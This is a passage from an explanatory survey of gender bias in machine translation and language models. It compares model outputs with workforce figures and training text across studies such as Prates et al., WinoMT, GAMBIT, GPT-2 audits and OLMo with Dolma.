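In Spanish, accuracy fell about twice as much for women as for men, whatever the job, while in German the stereotype mattered too. Some of the losses may not be changes of gender, because a translation also counts as wrong if the job title is not in the dictionary. The results are still good evidence of algorithmic bias, since the systems for each language learned from the same text. They don't show whether the output was more skewed than that text, because the researchers did not measure how skewed the text was.

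*What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of hidden harm in M2M-100, a much larger system that covers 100 languages. Quantizing the model to 8 bits lowered average quality by only 0.6%, and pruning it by setting the 30% of weights closest to zero to zero lowered average quality by 6.6%. Both methods increased gender bias in several languages with plentiful training data.

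### Compressed language models

Many people run compressed language models to save memory. Recent studies of how compression affects stereotypes have had mixed results. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes the effect as an open question, with outcomes that depend on the method, the task and the group of people.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters before and after quantization. One of its tests was WinoBias, in which a model has to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, an attendant smiles at a driver and reminds "her" to collect the boss on time. The original version of one model correctly chose the driver. The version with 3-bit weights chose the attendant, and its explanation was that "her" refers to a woman. Across the models,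 quantization tended to widen the gap in accuracy between sentences that match stereotypes and sentences that don't. Storing weights in 8 bits usually changed little, and 3 bits did the most damage.

Measures based on probabilities moved the other way. Given pairs of sentences about gender, race or religion, the original Llama 3.1 model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version 73.4% of the time, and the 3-bit version did so 66.7% of the time. Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that the compressed models were more uncertain, not less biased, because both kinds of sentence had become less probable. The 3-bit Llama model was also much worse in general, scoring 42.6% on a broad knowledge test compared with 63.1% for the original. A model that processes sentences less accurately makes less use of evidence against a stereotype, so it could make more stereotyped mistakes even if its underlying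 associations had weakened.

An overall score can also hide changes that cancel out. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models and measured how often each model preferred the stereotyped answer. In Llama 3.1, one 3-bit method raised this preference by about 6 points for sentences about men and lowered it by about 4 for sentences about women, while the overall score hardly changed. A form of pruning lowered the same model's preference by 53.1 points for "secretary" but only 2.2 points overall. The "secretary" figure is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of about 14 to 78 points, but even the low end is far larger than the overall change.

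Newer models seem to handle stereotypes about as well after moderate compression as before it. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with open-ended questions and counted how often they challenged, corrected or declined to repeat a stereotype. Down to 4 bits per weight, the rate stayed within 5 points of the original. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points, partly because Qwen often stopped writing and repeated the prompt. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found a steadier decline in three models, which gave more stereotyped answers and chose "unknown" less often with each cut in precision. Neither result is specific to gender.

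Distillation, another form of compression, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) found that distilled models treated men and women more unequally than the models they imitated. In translation, the small model usually learns from the large model's beam-search output, so any skew the search adds becomes part of the small model's training data.

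Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained small models on several translations of each sentence instead of one, including translations drawn by sampling. The sampled translations were often worse than those from beam search, but the small models trained on several translations translated better and amplified gender bias less than those trained on one. Both kinds of small model were 2–5% of the size of the large ones, so at least part of the extra bias came from the choice of training examples rather than the loss of capacity.

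## Machine translation and the over-production of male or female forms

Compression makes translation systems less reliable about gender, but full-sized systems also produce "he" far more often than "she" when the source doesn't state a gender. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that the systems exaggerate the bias in their training data. Testing that requires comparing the translations with the training data, which the best-known study did not do.

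### Pronouns for 1,019 occupations

In the best-known study, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put each of 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into a simple sentence, such as the Hungarian "ő egy mérnök". They used 12 languages in which such a sentence need not reveal the person's gender, including Finnish, Turkish, Japanese and Swahili. In April 2018 (or August, according to a later passage in the paper), they used Google Translate to translate the sentences into English and counted the pronouns.

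Overall, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% had a female one and 15.9% had a gender-neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. The figures varied widely by source language.

| Source language | Female (%) | Male (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 34.4 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Hungarian | 34.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| Estonian | 17.4 | 72.2 | 0.5 |
| Malay | 3.8 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
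| Turkish | 2.7 | 62.8 | 18.7 |
| Japanese | 0.0 | 66.9 | 24.4 |
| Basque | 0.4 | 5.5 | 58.6 |

The jobs and the target language were the same each time, so the differences must come from how Google's system handled each source language or from the translated text it had learned from. Because of these differences, no single figure describes how often the system used male forms in English.

Prates and colleagues did not expect an even split. They assumed that a translation tool should reflect at most the inequality in society, and called it biased if it wrote male pronouns more often than men's share of the jobs would justify. Women's share of employment, averaged over all the occupations, was 35.94%, about three times the 11.76% of translations with a female pronoun. (For occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, the researchers used the figure for the broader category.)

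This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the 11.76% is a share of all the translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Of the gendered pronouns, 16.6% were female, which is still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

The same correction can be made for each category of job. In this table, the right-hand column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Category | Women in the US workforce (%) | Female share of gendered pronouns (%) |
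|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1 | 36.4 |
| Education, training and library | 73.0 | 30.7 |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2 | 15.8 |
| Legal | 52.8 | 14.1 |
| Computer and mathematical | 25.5 | 5.9 |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0 | 12.2 |

In most job categories, Google Translate's pronouns skewed more male than the workforce, even where women are the large majority. But in construction and repair, it wrote "she" more often than the workforce would suggest. The gap in female share between healthcare support and construction shrank from 84 percentage points in the workforce to 24 in the translations. Averaging over languages explains some of this narrowing, since the Japanese sentences never produced a female pronoun, while the Finnish and Hungarian ones produced significantly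 more female than male pronouns for healthcare jobs.

Prates and colleagues also report no correlation between women's share of a job and the frequency of female pronouns. Their table of categories suggests there was one, since women are the majority of workers in all six categories with the most female pronouns.

In a smaller test with 21 adjectives, "shy" got a female pronoun in 36% of the translations and "guilty" never did.

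In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. Google explained that by offering only one translation, the system had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". Google was describing data bias, and its explanation leaves open whether the system had added any bias of its own.

### How the claim grew

Vanmassenhove made a stronger claim soon afterwards in a doctoral thesis, *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Vanmassenhove describes a study as showing that Google's system overgenerates male or female nouns for professions "even when taking into account the already existing bias in the data", and adds that one could therefore speak of algorithmic bias on top of biased data.

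Vanmassenhove explains in a footnote to the thesis that "the data" refers to demographic data, although a reader would naturally take it to mean the training data. The study cited is by Prates and colleagues, who counted pronouns, not nouns, and compared them with American employment figures. Vanmassenhove also notes that Prates and colleagues only allude to algorithmic bias and offer no further evidence for it. They did suggest that the bias might come from the training data, and wrote that the male defaults still lacked a clear justification.

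Repeating the sentence without the footnote changes a comparison with the workforce into a comparison with the training text. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, a later book chapter (Vanmassenhove, 2024), describes the finding more accurately as a pronoun imbalance greater than the one in society.

The difference matters because the training text may overrepresent men relative to the workforce. Of the gendered pronouns in Google's output, 16.6% were female. The system would have softened the skew if 10% of those in its training text were female, and amplified it if 25% were. Prates and colleagues did not examine the training text.

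The text used to train translation systems is likely to skew male. Google's system initially learned from transcripts of the United Nations and the European Parliament. In Europarl, a public collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament, Vanmassenhove found two male speakers for every female one. This imbalance affects grammar as well as topics, because a French speaker who says "I am happy" must choose between the masculine "heureux" and the feminine "heureuse".

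In a small experiment in the same thesis, Vanmassenhove put 111 French reflexive verbs, which often mark gender, through Google Translate in 2019, and none came out with a feminine ending. Yet the system translated "I was raped" with the feminine "violée". The masculine form was close to a default, but certain words could override it.

### What a one-answer system can match

A second problem with the workforce baseline is that a system that always gives the same answer cannot match it. If women hold 60% of the jobs in an occupation, no fixed choice of pronoun will be female 60% of the time. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, therefore compare Google Translate with the best possible one-answer translator, which uses the pronoun of the majority. Their score is

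B = (E − E₀) / E₀

where E is the percentage of workers whom the system's pronoun does not fit, and E₀ is the same percentage for the best translator. For the occupation with 60% women, "she" has an error of 40 and a score of 0. "He" has an error of 60 and a score of (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5.

The same reasoning explains part of the gap that Prates and colleagues found. Nine of their 22 categories have a female majority, containing 285 of the 1,019 occupations. A system that gave every occupation the pronoun of its category's majority would write "she" 28% of the time, although the average share of women is 36%. This figure is rough because a category can contain both mostly male and mostly female jobs. It suggests that the one-answer rule accounts for some of the fall from 36% to 16.6%, but not all of it.

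Farkas and Németh machine-translated 742 occupations from Hungarian into English in April 2020 and compared the pronouns with the 2011 Hungarian census. For 35% of the occupations, the pronoun did not match the gender of most workers. Mostly female occupations were translated with "he" 67% of the time, while mostly male ones were translated with "she" only 14% of the time. A comparison with American employment figures showed a similar pattern.

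They also surveyed 1,000 Hungarian adults about how masculine or feminine 100 of the occupations seemed. Google Translate's pronouns conflicted with the respondents' views on 20% of these occupations and with the census on 30%. Its choices therefore matched people's beliefs more closely than the gender makeup of the workforce, as Garg and colleagues had found for word embeddings. Capitalizing the first letter of the sentence or leaving out the Hungarian word for "a" could change the pronoun, so the system may have only slightly favored one pronoun over the other in some cases.

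The new score is no longer unfair to systems that give only one answer, but it still uses the workforce and people's beliefs as baselines. A system that accurately reproduced the skew of a heavily male training text would score badly against both.

### Retranslating the training text

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, ran a test that does use the training data. They trained three kinds of system to translate Europarl from English into French and Spanish, using nearly 1.5 million pairs of sentences for each language:

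- a phrase-based statistical system, an older design that picks likely translations for short phrases and joins them together
- a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence word by word
- a Transformer, the design on which today's large language models are based

They then had each system translate the English sentences it had been trained on and compared the results with the human translations in its training data. Because both sets of translations cover the same sentences, this avoids the mismatch between prompts and training examples that inflated the figures for image generators. Training on the human translations should also have made it as easy as possible for the systems to reproduce the original proportions.

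Many words still disappeared. The table shows the share of distinct words in the human translations that each system never used, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| System | French words lost | Spanish words lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 34% | 38% |
| Recurrent network | 73% | 78% |
| Transformer | 67% | 73% |

Nearly all of the lost words were rare. In the French Transformer, for example, only three of the 87,561 missing words were more common than average in the human translations. The combined frequency of common words rose in every system, although some of them became less frequent.

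The researchers also examined how the systems translated 15 English words. Human translators had translated "picture" into Spanish as "imagen", "imágenes", "visión", "foto", "fotos" and "fotografías", among others. "Imagen" was their most common translation, and all the systems used it even more often. "Imágenes" remained frequent, the other translations became less common, and the rarest disappeared.

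Vanmassenhove and colleagues conclude that their results can be called a form of algorithmic bias. This is fair for word frequencies, since the output differed from the training text on the same sentences. But the study measured words in general and did not count masculine and feminine forms. The researchers suggest that the same process could explain the overuse of male forms, because a system's choice between "intelligent" and "intelligente" for an English speaker of unknown gender is much like its choice between "imagen" and "foto". This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

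The loss is also larger partly because the researchers did not split rare words into pieces, called subword units. Most neural translation systems do this so that they can build words they have seldom seen. The researchers avoided it so that the splitting would not affect their word counts, but their systems then had to learn each rare word whole, sometimes from very few examples.

The study included a second round of training on back-translated text, a common way to create more training data:

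1. The researchers trained systems in the reverse direction, from French and Spanish into English.
2. These systems translated the French and Spanish halves of the training set into English.
3. New systems learned to translate from this machine-made English into the original French and Spanish.

The machine-made English had a much smaller vocabulary. In the Spanish set, the original English had 113,692 distinct words, while the recurrent network's version had 27,349 and the Transformer's had 40,629. The new systems did not consistently lose more variety than the earlier ones. In French, the recurrent system missed slightly fewer words than before and the Transformer slightly more. The overall shift towards common words was smaller in all six comparisons, though in one case only barely. One likely reason is that the French and Spanish that the systems learned to write still came from people.

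### One word for a president

*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) repeated the test on the same collection with subword units. The machine translations again had less variety than the training text on all nine measures, although the neural systems lost less of it than before. For French, the neural systems' ratio of distinct words to total words was 30–37% of the human figure in 2019 and 52–69% in 2021. Much of the earlier loss therefore probably came from leaving out subword units.

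The effect on the whole text is smaller than the loss of vocabulary suggests, because rare words make up little of any text. The thousand most common French words accounted for 79.8% of the human translations and between 81.8% and 83.0% of the machine translations.

The follow-up also contains a result about gender. The researchers counted the forms of the French word for "president" to illustrate a measure of how evenly a system uses a word's different forms. The last column is calculated from their counts.

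| Source of the French text | "président" | "présidente" | Feminine share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations (training text) | 93,774 | 1,490 | 1.56% |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 496 | 0.50% |
| Recurrent network | 95,272 | 291 | 0.30% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 0.66% |

The training text was already overwhelmingly masculine, and the output of every system was even more so. The Transformer, the best of them, lost 59% of the feminine singular forms, and the recurrent network lost 80%. The feminine plural "présidentes" fell from eight uses to one in the phrase-based system and to none in the other two. This is bias amplification in the strict sense because the baseline is the training text, unlike in the figures for Google Translate.

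Vanmassenhove writes in her 2024 chapter that the masculine singular became even more common after training. Its share among the four forms did rise in every system, but the Transformer wrote "président" slightly less often than the human translators had.

This is one word in one collection of parliamentary speeches, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. The counts also combine English sentences that state the president's gender, such as those that begin "Madam President", with sentences that do not. Some of the missing feminine forms could therefore be mistranslations of sentences that identified the president as a woman. The loss could come from what the systems learned or from the method they use to search for a probable translation, such as beam search.

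There is also evidence that a translation system's architecture affects its gender bias. According to Vanmassenhove, Costa-jussà and colleagues reported in 2022 that, among systems trained on the same text, those with separate components for each language were less biased than those that shared one set of components between languages.

### When the sentence states the gender

The choice of baseline doesn't matter when the source makes the gender clear. Vanmassenhove gives the example "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", which Google Translate rendered in Dutch as "mijn man is kleuterjuf", using a feminine word that means roughly "kindergarten miss". The teacher is a man, so the feminine form is wrong regardless of how many kindergarten teachers are women in the world or in the training text.

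WinoMT, a test set by Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, consists of 3,888 English sentences with two people and a pronoun. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", for example, "her" refers to the doctor. A Spanish translation should therefore have "la doctora" and not "el doctor". The set has almost equal numbers of men and women, and it is balanced between roles that match the stereotype for the job and roles that go against it. (Another 240 sentences have a gender-neutral pronoun.)

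The scoring is automatic. One program matches each English job title to its translation, and another identifies the gender from the word's form or its article. The results agreed with human judges 87% of the time, close to the 90% agreement between the judges.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems on eight target languages, and two academic systems on one language each. The commercial systems' accuracy ranged from 28.9% for SYSTRAN in Ukrainian to 74.1% for Microsoft in German. Google Translate scored 63.6% in French, 53.1% in Spanish and 37.7% in Russian. In most languages, even the best system often did little better than guessing.

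Two further figures show what kinds of mistakes the systems made. They are the differences in F1 score between men and women and between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped roles. The F1 score for women, for example, falls both when a system fails to translate a female doctor as female and when it translates a male doctor as female.

| System and target language | Accuracy (%) | Men minus women | Stereotyped minus counter-stereotyped |
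|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Amazon, Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Google, Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 |

Every commercial system did better on stereotyped roles than on non-stereotyped ones in every language, by 5.3 to 47.3 points. A general shift towards masculine forms can make this gap small, because a system that makes nearly everyone masculine gets female nurses wrong as well as female doctors. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations fit this pattern, with the smallest gap between roles and the largest between men and women. Microsoft's German translations did equally well for men and women overall but relied heavily on the stereotype for each job, as one would expect from a wider spread between occupations.

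In a further experiment, the researchers added "handsome" before the men's job titles and "pretty" before the women's. The pronoun in each sentence already showed the person's gender, but Google's accuracy still rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. A stereotyped adjective right beside the noun helped where a pronoun later in the sentence had not. This fits Hall and colleagues' image experiments, in which the networks also relied on the easier clue.

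WinoMT shows that a system makes errors and that the errors follow stereotypes. It does not measure amplification, because nobody compared the output with the proportions in the training text. Its sentences are also not typical, as the researchers acknowledge, because they all follow a few templates and none come from real documents. Some job titles also have only one form in the target language. The researchers give the example of French "soldat" (soldier), which they say has no feminine form.

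### Ambiguous jobs in recent systems

When the source leaves the gender open, there is no correct gender against which to measure accuracy, so recent studies have returned to counting gendered forms across many translations. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAMBIT, a collection of English texts that never reveal the worker's gender. It covers the whole international classification of occupations and includes short stories, news reports and conversations as well as single statements. The researchers had several systems translate the texts into Greek and French, then used a language model to find each job title in the translations and label it masculine, feminine or unclear.

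The translations kept the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average. In one example, Google Translate translated an English sentence about six people entering a bar into Greek, using masculine forms for the doctor, the CEO and the plumber, and feminine forms for the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner. The old pattern was still easy to find in 2025, more than six years after Google began offering two translations for some queries.

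To measure it, the researchers propose a score called GRAPE, which is calculated for each gender *g*:

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

where p is the share of translations with that gender and r is the share in a chosen reference. If 90% of the translations of "manager" are masculine, the masculine score is 0.8 against an even split and about 0.29 against a workforce that is 70% male. The researchers use both kinds of reference, and keep apart the two questions behind them: whether a system treats the genders equally, and whether it predicts who does the job.

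Because the score is relative, a small difference can produce a large score when the reference share is small. If women are 5% of plumbers and 10% of the translations are feminine, the feminine score is +1.0 and the masculine score is only −0.05, though both reflect the same difference of 5 percentage points. The formula would work equally well with the share in the training text as its reference, but the researchers did not use it that way.

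Translation systems also use cues other than jobs to choose a gender. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2025), in *GENDER1PERSON*, tested how systems translated 1,000 Amazon product reviews from English into Russian and Serbian, where a reviewer who writes "I bought this" has to use a masculine or feminine verb form. Most of the systems entered in a 2025 translation competition used masculine forms for the writer more often than feminine ones. The choice depended largely on the product, and even the systems that were balanced overall favoured masculine forms for some kinds of product and feminine forms for others, which a single average would have hidden.

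Large language models can also translate, and unlike older systems they can follow instructions about gender. In an early test, Vanmassenhove asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to translate from English into Italian and give the alternatives for each gender. The explicit request often led to further biases and inaccurate translations. That model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

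More recent tests compare chatbots with dedicated translation systems. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) uses sentences that combine jobs with adjectives, and others with "their" as an ambiguous or non-binary pronoun. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025) compares the two products on 175 sentences in five target languages, including sentences that name prestigious positions.

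### Bias in the scores

Developers often judge translations with quality estimation, in which a program scores a translation against its source text without needing a human translation for reference. Zaranis and colleagues (2024) found in *Watching the Watchers* that these scores can themselves be biased by gender.

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of this. It extends the GAMBIT texts to three source languages (English, Turkish and Finnish) and 11 target languages, with about 8,800 texts for each of the 33 language pairs. For each text, a language model wrote a masculine translation, then made a feminine version by changing only the gender of the job title and the words that agree with it. A fair score should be the same, or nearly the same, for both versions.

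A second language model checked a tenth of the translations for other differences. It accepted more than 90% of the pairs in every target language except Icelandic, where it accepted 87%. The researchers looked at about 100 of the rejected pairs and found that most were fine.

The measure is the difference between the two scores, as a percentage of the range of scores that the program gave on the whole test. If the masculine version gets 0.82, the feminine version gets 0.80 and the scores range over 0.40, the difference is 5%. The researchers applied it to ten scoring programs, including several entered in the 2025 competition. (They left out an eleventh, which reads only the source and so cannot distinguish the two versions.)

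The effect of such a small difference depends on how developers use the score. If a system generates both versions and keeps the one with the higher score, a constant preference of 0.02 is enough to make every translation masculine, just as greedy search turns a small difference in probability into a fixed choice. If developers instead use the score to select sentence pairs for training, feminine translations close to the cut-off will drop out. The next system will then learn from more masculine text, and anyone who compares its output with that text will classify the skew as data bias.

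## Occupations in language models, compared with the workforce and with the training text

Most audits of language models, like the best-known translation study, have compared the output with employment figures, which are public. Only a few studies compare a model with its training text, because companies rarely publish that text.

### GPT-2 and American employment

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) studied the smallest version of GPT-2, which was then the most downloaded text-generation model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. They gave it openings such as "The woman works as a" and collected 396,000 completions at the default settings. Many openings added an ethnicity, a religion or another attribute, or used a first name instead.

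These prompts state the gender and leave the job open, whereas employment figures give the share of women in each job. To compare the two, the researchers had to convert one into the other. If W is women's share of the whole workforce, the female share of a job in the output is

W × P(job | woman) / [W × P(job | woman) + (1 − W) × P(job | man)]

Suppose GPT-2 assigns the job of plumber to 0.2% of women and 1.8% of men. If women are 47% of all workers, they make up about 9% of the model's plumbers.

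Kirk and colleagues could match 44 of the 50 most common jobs in GPT-2's output to US employment figures for 2019. The order of these jobs from most male to most female was similar in the output and the workforce, with a Kendall's tau of 0.628. But the jobs in the output were less segregated by gender. Where women hold less than a quarter of the real jobs, their share in the output was on average 8.7 percentage points higher than in the workforce, and where they hold more than three quarters, it was 6.5 points lower.

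The method sets women's overall share to the real one, so it cannot detect a general shift towards men or women. Random errors would also produce some narrowing, because the estimate for a job with 3% women has much more room to be too high than too low.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the training text may overrepresent people in jobs unusual for their gender, since people are more likely to write about a male nurse or a female plumber. Seshadri and colleagues studied captions of mechanics that had this kind of skew. Another result suggests that a label in the prompt can lead a model to draw on an unusual kind of text. GPT-2 gave 4% of "Buddhist men" the occupation of monk, a far higher share than is possible in the United States, perhaps because writers mention a man's religion mainly when it matters to the story.

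GPT-2 gave women a narrower range of jobs than it gave men. Eight jobs made up half of its completions for women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs in its completions for women (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) made up 41% of the total, while the five most common jobs among American women account for 17% of those in work. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%.

So GPT-2 reduced the gender skew within jobs but concentrated women in fewer of them. Both can be true because women's share of nurses depends only on how women's rate of nursing compares with men's. If a model triples both rates, that share stays the same, but many more of the women it describes are nurses.

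### Which person is "she"?

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four unnamed models from 2023 ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They wrote 15 sentences, each with one stereotypically male job and one stereotypically female job. They swapped the jobs and pronouns to make 60 versions, and gave each version to each model three times. They wrote new sentences because WinoBias, the standard test, was probably in the models' training data.

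The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". They pointed out that the sentence was ambiguous only 5% of the time. When the sentences included names, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun in 97–99% of cases, even when this went against the stereotype. The stereotype therefore mattered mainly when the sentence gave no other evidence of whom the pronoun referred to.

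The researchers compared the choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems and with American employment figures. The table shows Kendall's tau.

| Pronoun | People's ratings | Employment figures |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "She" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The models matched people's beliefs better than they matched the workforce, as Garg and colleagues had found for word embeddings and Farkas and Németh for Google Translate. But the test had only 30 jobs, and the difference for "she" is too small to mean much.

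Kotek and colleagues also conclude that the models amplify stereotypes about women's jobs, because with "she" they chose male jobs less often, and female jobs more often, than the ratings and employment figures would suggest. But this comparison is flawed. Suppose 87% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women, and the sentence mentions one of each. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that "she" is the doctor is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.87), or 34%. A model that chose the doctor 34% of the time would be right, but it would appear to amplify the stereotype if its rate were compared with the 45%.

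The models also gave the same answer all three times in 90% of cases. A system that always gives the likelier answer would choose the nurse every time, so much of the exaggeration could come from how the models pick an answer rather than from what they have learned.

Asking the models to explain their choices did not help. In a sentence about a professor and a teaching assistant, one model matched "he" to the professor and "she" to the assistant, and gave the same explanation for both choices, that the pronoun refers to the closest noun. Kotek and colleagues regard such explanations as rationalisations.

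### Text about people whose gender is known

A model can also treat women and men differently when the prompt states both the job and the gender. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, sentence openings to complete, such as "she is a concrete placer and she aspires to". They used 436 job titles in English, with "he", "she" or "they", and 813 in Italian, in masculine, feminine and neutral forms. The neutral forms replace the ending with an asterisk, as in "avvocat*" for a lawyer. Two annotators labelled 4,500 of the completions.

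The models changed the person's gender in 0.33% of the English completions and 36.6% of the Italian ones. They never did so when the prompt was masculine, and most of the errors turned a woman or a person of unstated gender into a man. The Italian figure includes the forms with asterisks, which are rare in ordinary text, so it overstates how often the models changed a woman's gender. The models also had more chances to make the mistake in Italian, because adjectives and many nouns have to agree with the person's gender.

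The Italian models classified feminine job titles as abstract entities, such as businesses, rather than people in 12.3% of cases, compared with 1.9% for masculine titles. One likely reason is that some feminine titles have the same endings as words for machines, such as "-trice" in "lavatrice" (washing machine).

In English, 4% of the completions about women were about their appearance, compared with 1% for men. "Woman" was among the words most typical of feminine prompts in every model, but "man" was not among the top words for masculine prompts. Several models had "person" instead. Casula and colleagues take this as a sign that the models treat men as the norm.

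The study compared a model's text about women with its text about men in the same jobs, and did not use employment figures. Because the jobs were the same, the differences cannot simply reflect how many women do each job. They could still come from the training text, which may describe female and male nurses differently.

### More women in newer stories

When the prompt leaves the gender open, newer chatbots often write about more women than the workforce would suggest, as Chen and colleagues found in stories from ten models. Other audits have found smaller differences in the same direction:

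- *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares invented people in 41 occupations with US employment figures. Women were modestly over-represented on average, including among nurses and childcare workers. But men were over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, so the most male jobs became even more male.
- *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) uses an even split as its baseline for 25 occupations. The overall gap between female and male characters was only about 2%, although women were over-represented in more occupations than men were.
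- Spillner, whose study Finkley and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper on animal stories, found too many women in ChatGPT's stories about female-dominated fields and also in some about male-dominated ones.

However, the direction of the skew depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote about a higher share of women than the workforce has. But when Sabir and Sharma tested it on sentences about occupations that end in a pronoun, such as the one about the chef and the recipe, its result was 72% male and 27% female. Male main characters also far outnumbered female ones in Finkley and colleagues' animal stories. An auditor therefore can't measure a model's gender skew on one task and assume it applies to every use.

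### Why closed training text is a problem

None of these audits can separate inherited bias from amplification, because the gender shares in the models' training text are unknown, as they were for Google Translate.

If a model's gender associations for occupations match people's beliefs, the model may have copied the stereotype from its training text, or training may have strengthened a weaker one in the text. It is harder to tell which happened with chatbots, because they learn from both a large collection of text and a smaller set of examples and preferences, and most companies publish neither.

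A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can count what is in it and change it. *Rewriting History* (2025), for example, describes a method for swapping the pronouns near job titles in some of the documents used to train OLMo 2, an open model, and then repeating that part of the training.

### An early comparison with the training text

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained their own small LSTMs, the older design that van der Wal and colleagues also used, so they knew exactly what was in the training text. They used three collections: the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 (from Wikipedia), and a sample of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then sampled a million words from each model.

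For every word *w* except gendered words and very common ones such as "the", they calculated a score:

bias(w) = log [P(w | female) / P(w | male)]

Here P(w | female) measures how strongly *w* is associated with female words within ten words of it, adjusted for how common those words are. A score of 0 is neutral, and a positive score means *w* appears more with female words. With natural logarithms, a word twice as strongly associated with female words as with male words scores about 0.69.

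They then fitted a straight line to predict each word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. A slope above 1 would mean the model exaggerated the differences between words. They also averaged the size of the scores, ignoring their direction.

| Training text | Average in training text | Average in generated text | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
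| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

On these measures, the models reduced the skew. But Bordia and Bowman describe their results on amplification as mixed, and some individual words became more skewed. In the news collection, for example, the score for "designers" rose from 0.44 to 2.14.

The slopes probably exaggerate the reduction. Many words appear near a gendered word only a few times, so their scores in the training text are partly due to chance. A model is unlikely to reproduce this chance variation, so the fitted line is flatter even if the model has learned the real associations perfectly. Noise also distorts the averages, because it makes the scores larger in both texts, though not necessarily by the same amount.

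Still, Bordia and Bowman avoided two problems of other studies. They used nearly the same count for both texts, and they sampled the output, so a preference for the most likely word could not have added to the skew. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the scores covered words in general rather than occupations.

### OLMo and its training text

The study by Thaler and colleagues is much larger and deals directly with occupations. The researchers tested three versions of OLMo 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.46 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a public collection called Dolma. The first was the base model, the second had instruction tuning (training on example answers), and the third also had preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers).

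Their list of 220 occupations ran from accountant to zoologist. For each, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it, split them into sentences, and counted the male and female words, such as "he" and "father", in the sentences containing the occupation.

To generate the texts, the researchers wrote 13 neutral, five positive and five negative prompts. The base model continued phrases such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the two tuned models were given requests, such as one to describe a specific person who is a plumber. With 50 responses per prompt and four decoding settings, each model produced about a million texts. The researchers counted a text as female if all its gendered words were female and as male if they were all male, and discarded the rest.

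They measured the skew as the average distance from an even split. With two genders, their formula simplifies to

distance = (1/N) Σ |p − 0.5|

where *p* is the female share for an occupation and N is the number of occupations. The score is 0 if every occupation is evenly split and 0.5 if each one belongs entirely to one gender. Homemaker, the most female occupation in Dolma, has a female share of 84.8% and so a distance of about 0.35.

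Only 28 of the 220 occupations in Dolma lean female, and women's share is mostly below their share of the workforce.

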